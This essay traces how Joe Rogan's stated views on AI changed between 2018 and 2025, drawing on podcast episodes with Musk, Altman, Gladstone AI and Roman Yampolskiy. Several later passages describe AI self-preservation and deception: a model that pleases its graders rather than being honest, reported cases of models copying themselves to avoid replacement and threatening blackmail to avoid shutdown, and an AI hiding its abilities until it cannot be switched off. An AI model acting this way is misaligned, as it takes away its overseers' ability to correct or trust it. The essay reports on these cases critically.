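# How Joe Rogan's stated views on AI changed from 2015 to 2025

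## Science fiction, Sam Harris and Elon Musk: Rogan's views up to 2018

Joe Rogan, born in 1967, is an American comedian and a commentator for the Ultimate Fighting Championship, a mixed martial arts promotion. Since December 2009 he has hosted *The Joe Rogan Experience*, a podcast of informal conversations that run from one hour to more than five. By 2015 it was among the most popular podcasts in the world, and by November 2026 it had passed 2,570 episodes and had about 21 million subscribers on YouTube. Artificial intelligence (AI) has come up on the show for more than a decade. Rogan is not an AI researcher, and he gives his opinions on the subject while talking about other things, so any account of his views has to rely on those remarks.

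### Reading a talk show as evidence

What Rogan says as a host is not always his own opinion. On 7 September 2018, in episode #1169, he interviewed Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and suggested that humanity was in "almost like a doomsday countdown". In the transcript that The Singju Post published, he was guessing at what Musk believed. When Musk replied that it was not necessarily doomsday, Rogan offered "out of control" instead. He also jokes constantly and does voices, and much of what he said about AI that night was in the character of a machine disgusted by people. Remarks that he brings up himself, introduces as something he has wondered about for years, or repeats to other guests are better evidence of his views than his reactions are.

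Transcripts can misattribute or garble what was said. Sonix's *Joe Rogan Experience #1169*, an automated transcript of the Musk interview, has no speaker names. It breaks Musk's answer about phones into separate turns, so a reader who assumes that the speakers alternate would attribute to Rogan the claim that people are already cyborgs. The Singju Post names the speakers and gives the whole speech to Musk, whose argument it plainly is. But The Singju Post also contains an error. Where Sonix has Musk saying that the human limbic system (the brain's machinery of emotion and drive) "informed" AI, The Singju Post has "isn't formed", which reverses the meaning. Musk went on to call AI "our id writ large", so Sonix must be right. The transcripts also differ on a joke about Hillary Clinton, which one splits between the two men and the other gives to a single speaker.

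### Films, robots and uploaded minds

Most of the evidence for how Rogan thought about AI before it frightened him comes from his later recollections. In May 2024, talking to the founders of the AI-risk consultancy Gladstone AI, he recalled a "2045" conference in New York. The description fits the Global Future 2045 congress of June 2013. The 2045 Initiative, which the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov had founded two years earlier in the hope of moving human minds into artificial bodies, organised the congress. That July, Rogan's television series *Joe Rogan Questions Everything* began on the Syfy channel. In its six episodes, he and the comedian Duncan Trussell investigated subjects such as Bigfoot, psychics and UFOs. A machine that could hold a human mind would have fitted among those subjects, as another strange thing that might turn out to be real.

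The 2018 interview shows traces of this outlook. Before either man had raised AI as a danger, Rogan returned to a joke he said he had made before, that Musk was an alien. Perhaps, he said, Musk was "some AI creature that's superior to people", made by humans and hanging around for a while to fix things. In this fantasy, the superior machine is helpful. Later he compared Musk's warnings to a scene in a film about a robot takeover, compared virtual reality to *Ready Player One*, and brought up the futurist Ray Kurzweil's idea of people downloading themselves into a computer. To think about the future, he suggested comparing the bulky mobile phone Gordon Gekko carries in *Wall Street* with a Galaxy Note 9, then asking what a virtual-reality headset will be in ten years. His children loved the headset, but he had used it only a couple of times because it "kind of freaks me out".

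Rogan also asked Musk whether people had become more willing to listen. He said AI came up more often than it had five or ten years earlier, when it "seemed like science fiction".

### Which conversation with Sam Harris?

Rogan told Musk that he had not considered the danger of AI until he did a podcast with Sam Harris, the philosopher and neuroscientist who wrote *The End of Faith*. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with his "2045" memory, since someone who remembered a 2013 conference on artificial bodies had surely thought about machine minds before. Most likely, he had thought about them without being afraid.

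Harris had been on the show several times by 2018, and Rogan did not say which visit he meant. An early one seems unlikely, because Swell AI's *Transcript for #410* opens in the middle of a discussion of Islam and whether progressives shield it from mockery. AI could still have come up hours later, but religion was then the main subject of Harris's public arguments. By 2015 he was also writing about AI. In *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, Harris (2015) argued that computers will keep improving unless people destroy themselves first. He also argued that the brain proves matter can acquire general intelligence, and he saw no reason why a sufficiently advanced computer could not do the same. He concluded that machines with superhuman intelligence were increasingly likely to exist eventually. He also appeared on Rogan's show that year.

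Harris returned to the podcast in June 2016 for four and a half hours, and the two men certainly discussed AI then. *Marathon Man* (Spingies, 2016), an hour-by-hour guide to the episode for the blog Why Evolution Is True, lists AI and "its implications for humanity" at the end of the fourth hour, after boxing, zoos, population growth and wealth inequality. It is unclear whether this was the conversation that scared Rogan or a follow-up to one the year before. Harris's essay makes 2015 a natural guess, but does not confirm it.

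The episode description for This Week in Startups' *Sam Harris on threat of AI, chasm btwn insiders & public* (2017) traces Harris's preoccupation with AI to "an initial conversation with Elon Musk". This is one line of publicity copy, but if it is accurate, some of Musk's alarm had reached Rogan through Harris years before Musk appeared on Rogan's podcast.

Readers of Spingies's guide argued in the comments about whether Rogan had views of his own. One complained that he "generally buys into whatever his guests happen to be peddling". Another answered that he often admits he might be wrong, and that he pushes back. Blog comments are weak evidence, but the complaint matters here because a host who simply adopts his guests' views would have been frightened by Harris in one year and resigned with Musk in another.

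### The genie and the fatalist

AI came up in episode #1169 when Rogan marvelled at how much Musk got done. Musk replied that it was not bad for a human, but that people would not be able to match AI. Rogan said that Musk frightened him when he talked about AI, and that Harris did too. He said he had learned from Harris that AI was a genie and that "once it's out of the bottle, you're never getting it back in".

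Rogan brought up the genie before Musk had made any case for alarm in the interview, and a few exchanges before Musk described his own state of mind. When Rogan asked whether AI was one of his main worries, Musk said that it was, though less than it used to be, "mostly due to taking more of a fatalistic attitude". Rogan took this to mean that Musk had lost some of his hope and so worried less, and Musk largely agreed. Musk said the outcome was not necessarily bad, but it was "definitely going to be outside of human control", and the nearer danger was people using AI as a weapon against each other.

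Rogan already feared AI before this interview with Musk, and he could say where his fear came from. Musk's earlier public warnings had probably strengthened it, however. Rogan mentioned reading several interviews in which Musk gave these warnings, and he recalled Musk's tweet about a Boston Dynamics robot, which predicted that such machines would one day move too fast to see without a strobe light.

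Musk introduced fatalism, the belief that uncontrollable AI will arrive whatever people do. Fatalism can go with dread, calm or hope, and Musk was fairly calm. Rogan asked whether his attitude came from one specific thing or "just the inevitability of our future". Musk said he had spent years trying to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, and nobody had listened. Rogan returned to the subject twice more, each time treating fatalism as Musk's position and as something that needed explaining. He said "This is just inevitable" while leading into another question about Musk's attitude, but it is hard to tell whether he was giving his own opinion or summarizing Musk's.

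Rogan's dread is clearer. He called it "spooky" that an AI able to improve itself might do thousands of years of innovation very quickly. He said humans would then be ridiculous biological creatures "trying to stop the gods", pleading to keep their finite lifespans and their Norman Rockwell paintings. Musk answered more evenly that it could be terrible or great, and that either way "we will not control it".

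### Ants, gadgets and the thing to come

Between those exchanges Rogan described an idea of his own, which he said he had been thinking about "a lot over the last few years". He said people are obsessed with having the latest thing, such as the newest phone, the next Tesla update or the new MacBook, and that their spending pays for innovation. This obsession seemed to him closer to an instinct than a choice, so he did not think it possible that people would "pump the brakes". He thought all this was bound to lead to "some incredible point". He compared people to ants building an anthill and said "our job is to somehow fuel this".

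This is the earliest full statement covered here of what can be called Rogan's successor idea, the suggestion that humanity's role is to produce the next, non-biological form of intelligence. In 2018 he left the end product vague, speaking of technology in general and of an "incredible point". Musk named AI as the end product, answering that people seemed to be "the biological bootloader for AI". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) Musk added that he had first made this comment some years earlier, so Rogan may have picked up a version of it from him. The interview shows only that Rogan raised the idea first that night and said it was an old one of his.

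Rogan returned to the idea after a long digression about chimpanzees. He said he had "often wondered" whether humanity's ultimate goal was "to give birth to some new thing", and this time he gave a different reason. He argued that most technology was not making people happier, so if they pursued it anyway, they must be doing so for something else.

The anthill argument explains why so much money goes into electronics, but it does not show that this appetite is leading anywhere, let alone to a thinking machine rather than a better phone. Some tastes also run against new technology. Later in the same episode, Rogan himself noted a fashion for mason jars, raw wood and craft restaurants, and pictured people clinging to a log-cabin past and begging not to be taken yet. The two men had also already discussed an alternative to the argument from unhappiness. Musk attributed the pull of social networks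 to "limbic resonance": the better a product plays on people's emotions, the more they use it. Rogan agreed, and suggested that this was probably why Instagram was more enticing than Twitter. If Musk is right, people can be hooked on technology that makes them miserable without serving any larger purpose. The successor idea is weakly reasoned, but it is about as good evidence of what Rogan thought as the 2018 interview offers, because he raised it twice, unprompted, and both times called it a habit of mind.

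Rogan raised the idea of merging human brains with AI only as a question, asking whether people would merge with the technology or be replaced by it. Musk thought merging was probably the best outcome available and said it was the purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company. He argued that people can get information out only as fast as their thumbs can type, but that a fast enough connection would let AI work as a third layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system and the cortex. Rogan asked whether that meant mind reading, and a little later said the whole thing was "too freaky". He was curious and somewhat appalled, and he did not endorse the plan. The closest he came was a passing remark about "transcendence from whatever we are now into something that doesn't worry about death", made while discussing the eventual death of the universe.

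Rogan did more than echo his guests, and he disagreed with Musk about whether people live in a simulation. Musk argued that either games will become indistinguishable from reality or civilisation will end, so people are most likely living in a simulation already. Rogan fairly objected that they might instead still be on the way to building the first one.

### Who should handle it

They differed most clearly over government. Musk had warned President Obama, members of Congress and a meeting of all 50 governors about AI, and he still favoured a government committee that would first study it and then propose rules. He worried that regulation would come too slowly. By his account, the car industry had fought compulsory seat belts for more than a decade, and a similar delay would be too long once AI had become dangerous.

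Rogan granted that this was probably the government's job, but said he wanted Musk to do it instead. He imagined Mike Pence, then the vice president, holding forth on AI, and told the imaginary Pence to shut up. He objected to politicians' competence but did not argue that AI needed no restraint. When Musk pointed out that he had no power to regulate other companies, Rogan suggested that "maybe companies could agree". He said companies already had agreements against dumping toxic waste in the ocean and doing other profitable but terribly damaging things. Perhaps, he suggested, they could also agree not to switch on a machine that could think for itself and decide whether it wanted to survive.

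The example weakens his argument, because governments do restrain dumping at sea through law and treaties. It also conflicts with the anthill comparison. If people can hold back from something profitable because it is dangerous, the drive to build is not an instinct beyond anyone's control. Rogan does not seem to have noticed the conflict. In September 2018 he believed that AI could not be recalled once released, and he doubted that people would slow down before releasing it. Both views are central to fatalism, and he held them before Musk used the word. But he was not a thorough fatalist, because he was still looking for someone to stop it.

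Musk did not take up the idea of an agreement. Rogan was already speaking as the machine, asking why it should keep such a stupid, polluting life form around. Still in that role, he gave a few reasons: people sometimes made good music, great movies and beautiful art, and were sometimes fun to hang out with. Rogan said humans might look from the outside the way warring chimpanzees look to people. When Musk wondered how often anyone thinks about chimps, Rogan answered "all the time".

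## From thought experiments to ChatGPT: 2019 to 2023

Rogan's disagreement with Musk about simulations came up again a year later, when Rogan interviewed the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom on 11 September 2019 in episode #1350. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought to a wide audience the dangers of AI systems far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. But the two men spent most of their time on his simulation argument.

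Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: nearly all civilisations die out before they can run detailed simulations of people, nearly all that could run them choose not to, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation. The third possibility depends on how many people are simulated. Suppose that for every unsimulated person there are a thousand simulated people whose lives feel the same. Someone who cannot tell which group they belong to should put the chance of being simulated at 1,000 in 1,001, or about 99.9%.

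Rogan got stuck on that last step. Lex Fridman, an AI researcher and podcaster, raised the difficulty with Bostrom in 2020, in a clip titled *Nick Bostrom on the Joe Rogan Podcast Conversation About the Simulation*. He asked why somebody eventually building a simulation should mean that we are in one now. Rogan had raised the same objection with Musk, saying that people might still be on the way to building the first one. His objection is intuitive, since there must be a time before the first simulation. But Bostrom counts people across all of history, and most of those who see no finished simulation could themselves be inside one.

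Fridman was also a regular guest on Rogan's show and became a friend. When he introduced Rogan on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, in the episode *Joe Rogan*, he praised Rogan's curiosity about wild ideas "from chimps and psychedelics to quantum mechanics and artificial intelligence". Fridman was speaking as a fan, but his description fairly describes how Rogan saw AI at the time, as one wild idea among many.

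### A copy of his voice

In May 2019, four months before Bostrom's visit, the Toronto company Dessa released clips of a convincing AI imitation of Rogan's voice. Axios (2019) reported that Dessa's researchers claimed they could make it say any phrase they typed. The clips were more realistic than earlier fake audio. In one, the imitation Rogan said deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) were convincing him that "we're not far off from simulations after all". The real Rogan had told Musk something similar.

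Rogan replied on Instagram, and Maxim's *Joe Rogan Responds To His Eerily Accurate AI-Generated Robot Impersonator* reproduced his caption. He had listened to his AI double talking about chimpanzee hockey teams and found it "terrifyingly accurate". He said he had published so much of his speech that people could now make him say anything, so his position was to shrug, shake his head in awe "and just accept it". He added that the future was going to be really weird.

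Eight months earlier, Rogan had asked Musk to explain his fatalism about uncontrollable AI. Now Rogan was similarly fatalistic, though only about copies of his own voice. Dessa was more concerned about its invention, and its list of possible misuses included impersonating government officials and faking a politician's voice to manipulate an election.

### LaMDA and the "weird fog"

In June 2022 Google put one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, on leave. He had published his conversations with LaMDA, a large language model (an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to produce and analyse language), which he believed was sentient. Lodewick (2022) reported in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* that Lemoine also claimed LaMDA had asked him to find it a lawyer.

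Rogan discussed the case in July 2022, in episode #1840, with Marc Andreessen, an investor and co-founder of Netscape. According to Podcast Mentions' summary, *The Joe Rogan Experience #1840*, they considered whether a machine that feels sad and lonely should have rights, or even days off. They also discussed Kurzweil's idea of downloading minds, which Rogan had brought up with Musk, and asked whether each copy would have the same rights and identity as the original.

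Andreessen was sure that LaMDA was not alive. In the exchange quoted in Sportskeeda's *Joe Rogan in awe while discussing reports of Google creating sentient AI*, he said the computer was "playing back what people say", choosing whatever the user seemed to want to hear. He was also unimpressed by the Turing test, which a machine passes by convincing a person that it is human. He said chatbots had been fooling people for years, most easily when the subject was sex. An algorithm optimised to trick people would pass the test without any awareness, desire, regret or fear.

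Rogan was not fully persuaded. He answered that if LaMDA was not life, it was "in this weird fog of what makes a person a person". He pointed out that people also learn to respond to questions by imitating the language and culture of those around them.

This is a reasonable reply to the charge that LaMDA was only playing back what it had learned, because learning from others doesn't by itself rule out a mind. It doesn't answer Andreessen's better point, that a convincing performance is poor evidence of feeling when the system's whole purpose is to convince. But that point only weakens the case for sentience, and Andreessen went further by declaring that LaMDA had no inner life at all. Rogan was more cautious than either Lemoine or Andreessen because he left the question open.

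### "What have you done?"

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. When Fridman returned in early 2023 for episode #1934, Rogan began by talking about it. In Swell AI's *Transcript for #1934*, he tells Fridman, with some swearing, that ChatGPT scares him, and asks on behalf of everyone else what "your wacky coders" have done.

Fridman explained that the system starts as a huge network trained on text from the internet and on programming code, which he thought gave it something like reasoning. People then write examples of good answers, and many more people rank several of the system's answers to the same question. A technique called reinforcement learning uses those rankings to push the system towards answers people prefer. Fridman said that most of the knowledge was already in GPT-3, an impressive but often dumb model from about two years earlier, and that the improvement came from this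 extra training.

Rogan passed over the rankings and responded to Fridman's remark that researchers were still guessing at why the method worked so well, which he found "too close to human thinking". It reminded him of *Ex Machina*, in which a robot gets a man to fall in love with her. The subtlety of her performance scared him, and he said ChatGPT was doing the same thing and that its makers were "real close".

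People used aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and a similar gap in understanding does not make a machine human. The rankings would have given Rogan a better reason to worry, because a system that learns from people's preferences can learn what pleases or persuades them, whether or not it is true. Andreessen had offered a similar point as reassurance, since a chatbot that says what people want to hear need not be conscious, but that would not reassure someone worried about deception.

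In 2018 Rogan mostly imagined AI overpowering people or leaving them behind. With ChatGPT, he also began to worry that people would mistake it for a human. His friend Duncan Trussell had sent him jokes written by ChatGPT, including one about aliens that Rogan said sounded "exactly like how I would talk". In another, written in the style of the late comedian Mitch Hedberg, the speaker blamed gravity for having to sleep on a friend's floor. Rogan thought that was exactly right too, and suggested giving the technology to bands that had lost their touch. He then asked how long it would be before nobody could tell ChatGPT from a person. Fridman thought the capability was not far off, but that large companies would be nervous about letting the AI be too interesting.

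A few minutes later Rogan's producer, Jamie Vernon, showed some AI-made photographs of women on screen. Vernon said one of the arms looked wrong. Rogan disagreed, then looked more closely and conceded, "The hand goes the wrong way." He predicted that films would come next and that viewers would not be able to tell whether they were watching a real person.

Rogan and Fridman also acted out a commute in which a funny AI friend complains about work, then about the driver's girlfriend, and finally suggests murder. The exchange is weak evidence of what Rogan expected to happen, because it was a comic bit and Fridman added the suggestion of murder. But it came from Fridman's serious worry that people might one day get most of their intimacy and friendship from machines.

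Rogan also repeated some of his older fears. He said AI was going to "manipulate world governments" and that once it was out it would be copied. This was the genie he had described to Musk, but he was now talking about an existing product. Fridman welcomed the copying, arguing that if almost anyone could build these systems, and if most people are good, no single company would be able to hoard the power. Rogan did not respond to this argument before the photographs distracted him. He expressed more than fear, comparing ChatGPT to the alien signal in the film *Contact*, as though AI were sending "its first messages".

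Rogan's successor idea also changed. In the 2018 anthill version, people built something else, but now he described them altering themselves. When Fridman asked whether people need scarcity to be happy, Rogan said the real question was "are we going to stay people?", and that he did not think so. His reasons had little to do with chatbots. He talked about phone addiction and about the epidemiologist Shanna Swan, who blames chemicals in plastics for falling fertility. He then moved on to artificial wombs, and to parents removing anger, greed and jealousy from their children until humans became "some sort of sexless thing".

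Fridman doubted that a few software engineers from San Francisco should be tampering with billions of years of evolution. Rogan replied that clever monkeys tampering with everything "is a part of evolution", which may be true but doesn't address Fridman's question of whether it was wise. Rogan also wondered why suffering could not be engineered out, then admitted that he successfully keeps himself happy by making himself suffer all the time.

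### The imitation podcast

In October 2022 the voice-software company Play.ht released an AI-made interview between Rogan and Steve Jobs, who died in 2011. *All Synthetic, All the Time* describes it as the first in a series for which the public could suggest guests. Another imitation appeared the following April. Fox News' *AI generated Joe Rogan podcast stuns social media with 'terrifying' accuracy* described a 51-minute episode of "The Joe Rogan AI Experience", whose fake host introduced himself as Joe Rogan, "or at least that's what this AI model thinks I sound like". His guest was an imitation of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

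ChatGPT wrote the script, according to *Joe Rogan Sees ‘Very Slippery’ Future in Deepfake Joe Rogan Podcast* (2023), and the creator did not reveal how the voices were made. The two imitations debated the ethics of an AI-generated Eminem song and whether Musk could use AI to colonise Mars. For the second episode the creator chose Donald Trump as the guest, showing that anyone with the right software could now simulate an interview the real Rogan had refused to do. Rogan had told Fridman, in remarks quoted by Sportskeeda, that he had turned down every chance to have Trump on because he did not want to help him.

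On 11 April 2023 Rogan tweeted, "This is going to get very slippery, kids." OECD's *AI-Generated Joe Rogan Podcast Sparks Deepfake Concerns* (2023), an entry in the organisation's register of AI incidents, includes a summary that describes him as warning about "AI-driven misinformation and reputational harm". He may well have had both in mind, but he mentioned neither. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated.

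The tweet is similar in tone to his 2019 Instagram caption, and both use the word "kids". His worry about imitation began more than three years before ChatGPT, and the new technology did not obviously change his response to it. The imitations had grown from a few sentences to a whole conversation. In November 2023, PolitiFact checked a video of Rogan talking about Disneyland and listed the fakes of 2019, 2022 and 2023 among its sources.

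### Altman and Musk, autumn 2023

Sam Altman himself came on the show on 6 October 2023, in episode #2044. In the official clip, transcribed by Transcript LOL as *OpenAI CEO on Artificial Intelligence Changing Society*, Rogan asked whether the future AI brings will be good. Altman expected it to be very good overall, but said some jobs and parts of people's way of life would disappear. Rogan called that "a very honest answer" and added that "it seems inevitable at this point". He had also used the word "inevitable" with Musk in 2018, but it was hard to tell then whose opinion he was giving. This time it was his own, and Altman agreed. Rogan's opinion of Altman was less settled. TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Says OpenAI’s Sam Altman Comes Across Like He’s Running* reported that by July 2025 Rogan was comparing him to a politician.

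Rogan raised a new subject, jobs, which had not been among the fears he described to Musk in 2018. He asked what could be done for truck drivers and factory workers whom AI replaced. Altman said that ten years earlier he too would have expected AI to take manual work first, then some office work, and creative work last or never. Instead, he said, the opposite was happening, and for now AI was much better at single tasks than at whole jobs. Rogan immediately returned to truck drivers, factory workers and delivery drivers, and to the "massive vacuum" the loss of their jobs would leave. He seems to have missed Altman's point, even though earlier that year he had marvelled at a machine that could write his jokes.

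Altman expected some form of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but he thought money alone would not be enough because people also wanted a say in the future. He suggested giving each person an equal share of the AI system, about one eight-billionth, to use, sell or pool with others. Rogan said only that basic income "comes with a host of pitfalls".

Rogan returned to an older worry about the speed of AI, asking how long it would be, once AI was sentient and could make better versions of itself, before "we're literally dealing with a god". He had raised much the same fear with Musk in 2018, when he also spoke of gods.

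Altman separated two questions that Rogan had treated as one: how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and how quickly it will improve after that. AGI means an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Altman thought the safest course was for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly, and he doubted the old prediction that this improvement would take only days. He admitted that even a decade or three would be very short in historical terms.

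Musk returned on 31 October 2023, the day before he attended an international summit on AI safety in England. Five years earlier he had told Rogan that AI would be outside human control whatever anyone did. Since then he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful models and founded an AI company, xAI. According to Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* (2023), he now thought a good outcome was most likely, but he still wanted regulatory oversight. His main fear was that programmers would give AI the wrong values. He cited the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, who thinks the world would be better without people, and said an AI might reach the same conclusion and act on it.

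According to the headline, Rogan agreed with this fear, but his one remark in the article was about political bias in a chatbot, not the possibility that it might try to exterminate humanity. Musk had complained that ChatGPT was "pretty woke" and described a test in which it wrote a flattering poem about Joe Biden and an unflattering one about Trump. "That's a little sketchy," Rogan said. His objection is in tension with an idea he had put to Altman less than four weeks earlier, that the country needed an AI president because it would be "completely unbiased".

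## Gladstone AI and Roman Yampolskiy: the risk episodes of 2024 and 2025

In May 2024, seven months after Altman's visit, Rogan interviewed Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded Gladstone AI. They warn about AI professionally, and their company had recently written a report on the subject for the US State Department. Rogan opened the episode, #2156, with the phrase "the beginning of the end of time".

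### The Harris brothers

The brothers' case starts with scaling. Developers of large language models have found that a model's errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly as they add computing power and data. A company can therefore get a better model by spending more, although nobody can predict from this trend exactly which new abilities the model will have.

The next step in the argument is that training rewards a system's behaviour, but developers cannot directly see the goal behind it. A system that has learned to be honest may give the same answers during grading as one that has learned to satisfy its graders. If the second kind became far more capable than its makers, they might discover the difference too late to correct it. Such a system would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since that would interfere with almost any goal. The brothers favoured requiring companies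 to get a government licence before building the most powerful systems.

Rogan feared instead that AGI would despise people for deceiving themselves. He had played a similarly disgusted machine for Musk in 2018. The brothers' argument does not depend on contempt, because a system with the wrong goal could do enormous damage without having any opinion of people. Rogan shared their alarm, but seems to have had his own reasons for it.

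Rogan also asked them whether their efforts were futile. They said they had become more optimistic, and he finished the episode "at least slightly optimistic" himself. He may have been echoing his guests at the end of a long conversation, so his question is probably better evidence of his outlook than his closing remark. He asked Yampolskiy much the same question a year later.

When the brothers returned in April 2025, for episode #2311, Rogan began by asking what time it was on an AI doomsday clock. In 2018 he had spoken of a doomsday countdown only as a guess at Musk's view, but now it was the premise of his own question. The question was also a catchy way to open a show, and we cannot infer from it what time he thought it was. Audioscrape's transcript of the episode attributes some of the brothers' words to Rogan, so it is a poor basis for saying that he had adopted their views.

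### A ten-year ban on state rules

In June 2025 Rogan discussed a clause in President Trump's budget bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill". He had rarely discussed legislation when talking about AI. *Joe Rogan on AI Safety*, a short post by a listener (Michael_2358, 2025), described him as "astonished and appalled" during roughly the first 15 minutes of episode #2331.

The post slightly overstates the clause's scope by saying it would have outlawed the regulation of AI for ten years. The wording reproduced in No Agenda's *Java Shack* would have stopped states and their subdivisions from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating artificial intelligence models", with some exceptions. Congress could still have passed its own rules. The Senate removed the clause, as Paul, Weiss' *The State of U.S. AI Policy* explains, and Congress passed the bill without it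 in early July. Supporters' case for the ban went beyond protecting companies. *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025) regretted the loss of the clause because a shifting patchwork of state laws would hamper innovation and bring smaller benefits in return.

His horror at the proposal to block AI regulation for a decade is consistent with his 2018 wish to leave AI to Musk. In 2018 he doubted politicians' competence, but he never said that AI needed no restraint. His opinion of politicians had not improved by 2025. A few weeks after reacting to the proposal, he said that if you leave the job to volunteers, "you're only gonna get sociopaths", and he suggested drafting clever, benevolent people who did not want it.

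Rogan may have changed his view more recently. One listener, Michael_2358, recalled Marc Andreessen celebrating Trump's election on the show because Andreessen opposed the Biden administration's approach to AI regulation, and had the impression that Rogan agreed. If so, Rogan changed his mind within months. But this is only one person's impression of a host being agreeable, and Rogan may never have thought through what Andreessen's position would mean in law. Michael_2358 was also surprised that Rogan did not suspect Trump's venture-capital supporters of being behind the clause.

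### Following the money

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was the guest on episode #2345 in July 2025. He wrote his doctorate on keeping bots out of online casinos. He began working on AI safety around 2012, believing he could help solve it, but came to think that every part of the problem was unsolvable. His book is called *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. Rogan had already heard him on Lex Fridman's podcast, and said at the end of the episode that the earlier interview had scared him, "which is why we have this one".

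Speak's *#2345*, an automated transcript of the whole conversation, labels speakers by number and garbles many words, but Rogan's part is easy to follow. He began by saying that people gave him two very different answers about the dangers of AI, depending on how much money they had in it. Those with AI companies told him life would be easier and things cheaper. Then he would hear someone like Yampolskiy and wonder, "why do I believe him?"

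Yampolskiy immediately disputed Rogan's division between cheerful investors and worried scientists. He said the heads of the AI companies were all on record as saying that the technology could kill everyone. That was too sweeping, but several of them, including Altman and Musk, had warned of catastrophe. Rogan's division leaves out people who are worried about AI but are building it anyway.

Rogan then said he feels "gaslit" when people say they can control AI, and added, "I don't believe that they believe it." Yampolskiy, more charitably, thought that training and stock options could lead people to sincerely believe they might manage it. He admitted that he would probably take a safety job himself if a laboratory offered him $100 million. He also doubted that an honest chief executive could do much alone, since investors would replace anyone who stopped.

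A financial interest is a good reason to check someone's claims, but it does not prove them wrong. Rogan applied this test unevenly. He never asked whether Yampolskiy, who had written a book about uncontrollable AI, might have an interest too, and he made an exception for Musk, who owned an AI company. Yampolskiy said that Musk had once funded safety research but had decided that if superintelligence was going to kill everyone, it might as well be his. (The transcript says "Tyler" here, but Rogan's answer mentions the purchase of a social network to save free speech, so they clearly meant Musk.) Rogan replied that Musk did not think about it that way and felt he had to develop the best version, a defence Altman could also have offered.

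Rogan said he had nothing against Sam Altman, but compared interviewing him to talking to a politician during an election cycle, when a focus group has vetted every line. He complained that "you don't really get a real human response". He then said the people running AI companies would leave his studio and go on building "this fucking monster that's gonna destroy the human race".

Rogan had judged the conversation differently when it took place in October 2023, telling Altman that he had given "a very honest answer" about lost jobs. Politeness may explain some of the difference. Much had also happened since then, including the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and Rogan mentioned both Musk's dislike of Altman and what he called deception over OpenAI's profits. Yampolskiy brought up the board only after Rogan had given his new judgment, so he did not talk Rogan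 into it.

### What the percentages measure

By this time guests had given Rogan a wide range of figures for p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Musk put it at about 20% in episode #2281, in February 2025. Yampolskiy told Rogan that 30% was standard in the industry and that surveys of machine-learning experts gave the same number. He added that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said fifty-fifty. Yampolskiy's survey figure was too high. The median answer was 5% in the large survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts ran in 2023. Rogan supplied Yampolskiy's own estimate, which he remembered as 99.9%.

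These numbers are not quite comparable, though Rogan treated them as points on one scale. Musk was guessing how things would turn out, while Yampolskiy was reporting his confidence in an argument that control is impossible. Yampolskiy explained that his number was "another way of saying we can't control superintelligence indefinitely". When Rogan later asked about the remaining sliver of hope, Yampolskiy said it was the chance that he was wrong about his proofs.

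Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee that complex software is free of faults. Faults in ordinary software are tolerable because the damage can be repaired, as when a bank replaces a stolen credit card, but a superintelligence might leave no one to make the repair. He imagined a system that makes one mistake in every billion decisions and takes a billion decisions a minute. It would average one mistake a minute and have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of going ten minutes without one. He also pointed out that a safety mechanism would have to keep working as each generation of AI built a smarter one. More money and computing power reliably make AI more capable, he said, but nobody knows how to use them to improve safety at the same rate.

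The arithmetic is right if the mistakes are independent of each other, but it proves disaster only if a single mistake is enough to cause one. Most errors in most systems are survivable, and engineers design aircraft and power stations so that a disaster requires several failures at once. Yampolskiy's best answer is that a superintelligence could work against those defences, which a faulty engine cannot do. But he also told Rogan that people could lose control and still be quite happy, like animals in a very good zoo. He also feared outcomes worse than extinction, in which AI kept people alive to suffer. Someone could therefore be nearly certain that humans will lose control and still think it much less likely that they will all be killed.

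Rogan did not press him on this. Eighteen minutes in he asked, "Why are you freaking me out right away?" and joked that they could stop there. He said he had tried hard to listen to people who expected AI to be a net benefit, and that this would make him feel better for a while, but that their case "doesn't resonate". He mentioned Andreessen among those who called such warnings fear-mongering.

Rogan did not simply agree with his guests. He argued at length against Yampolskiy's belief that people live in a simulation, which Yampolskiy holds as firmly as his belief that superintelligence is uncontrollable. Rogan raised the same objection he had put to Musk and Bostrom, and Yampolskiy said he hoped Rogan was right.

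### Survival instincts

Rogan offered his own evidence that nobody could control AI. He said that a recent ChatGPT model had learned that its makers planned to replace it, and had started uploading itself to other servers and leaving messages for itself. His story resembles experiments in which some models tried to copy themselves in situations staged by researchers. No ChatGPT model escaped in those experiments. Rogan returned to the story an hour and a half later and said that he "really started getting nervous" at such "survival tendencies".

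Rogan has given different accounts of when he began to fear AI. In 2018 he said that Sam Harris had first made him see the danger, and in early 2023 he said ChatGPT scared him. The newer stories mattered to him because they seemed to show behavior that had previously only been predicted. He was more careful with another of them, in which a model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. He told listeners that it was an experiment and that researchers had planted the false information. Such a test is a reason for concern because it shows what a model may do when its options are arranged in a certain way, but it does not show how often the model would do so in other situations.

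Rogan also worried that tests would miss abilities an AI chose to hide. "If I was AI, I would hide," he said, meaning that it would conceal its abilities while people came to depend on it, until they could no longer switch it off. Yampolskiy agreed that people might surrender control gradually, without ever voting on it. Later Rogan looked up the story of a man who had proposed to his chatbot although he had a partner and a small child. Rogan suggested that AI might never need to attack anyone if it could give people companions so satisfying that they stopped having children.

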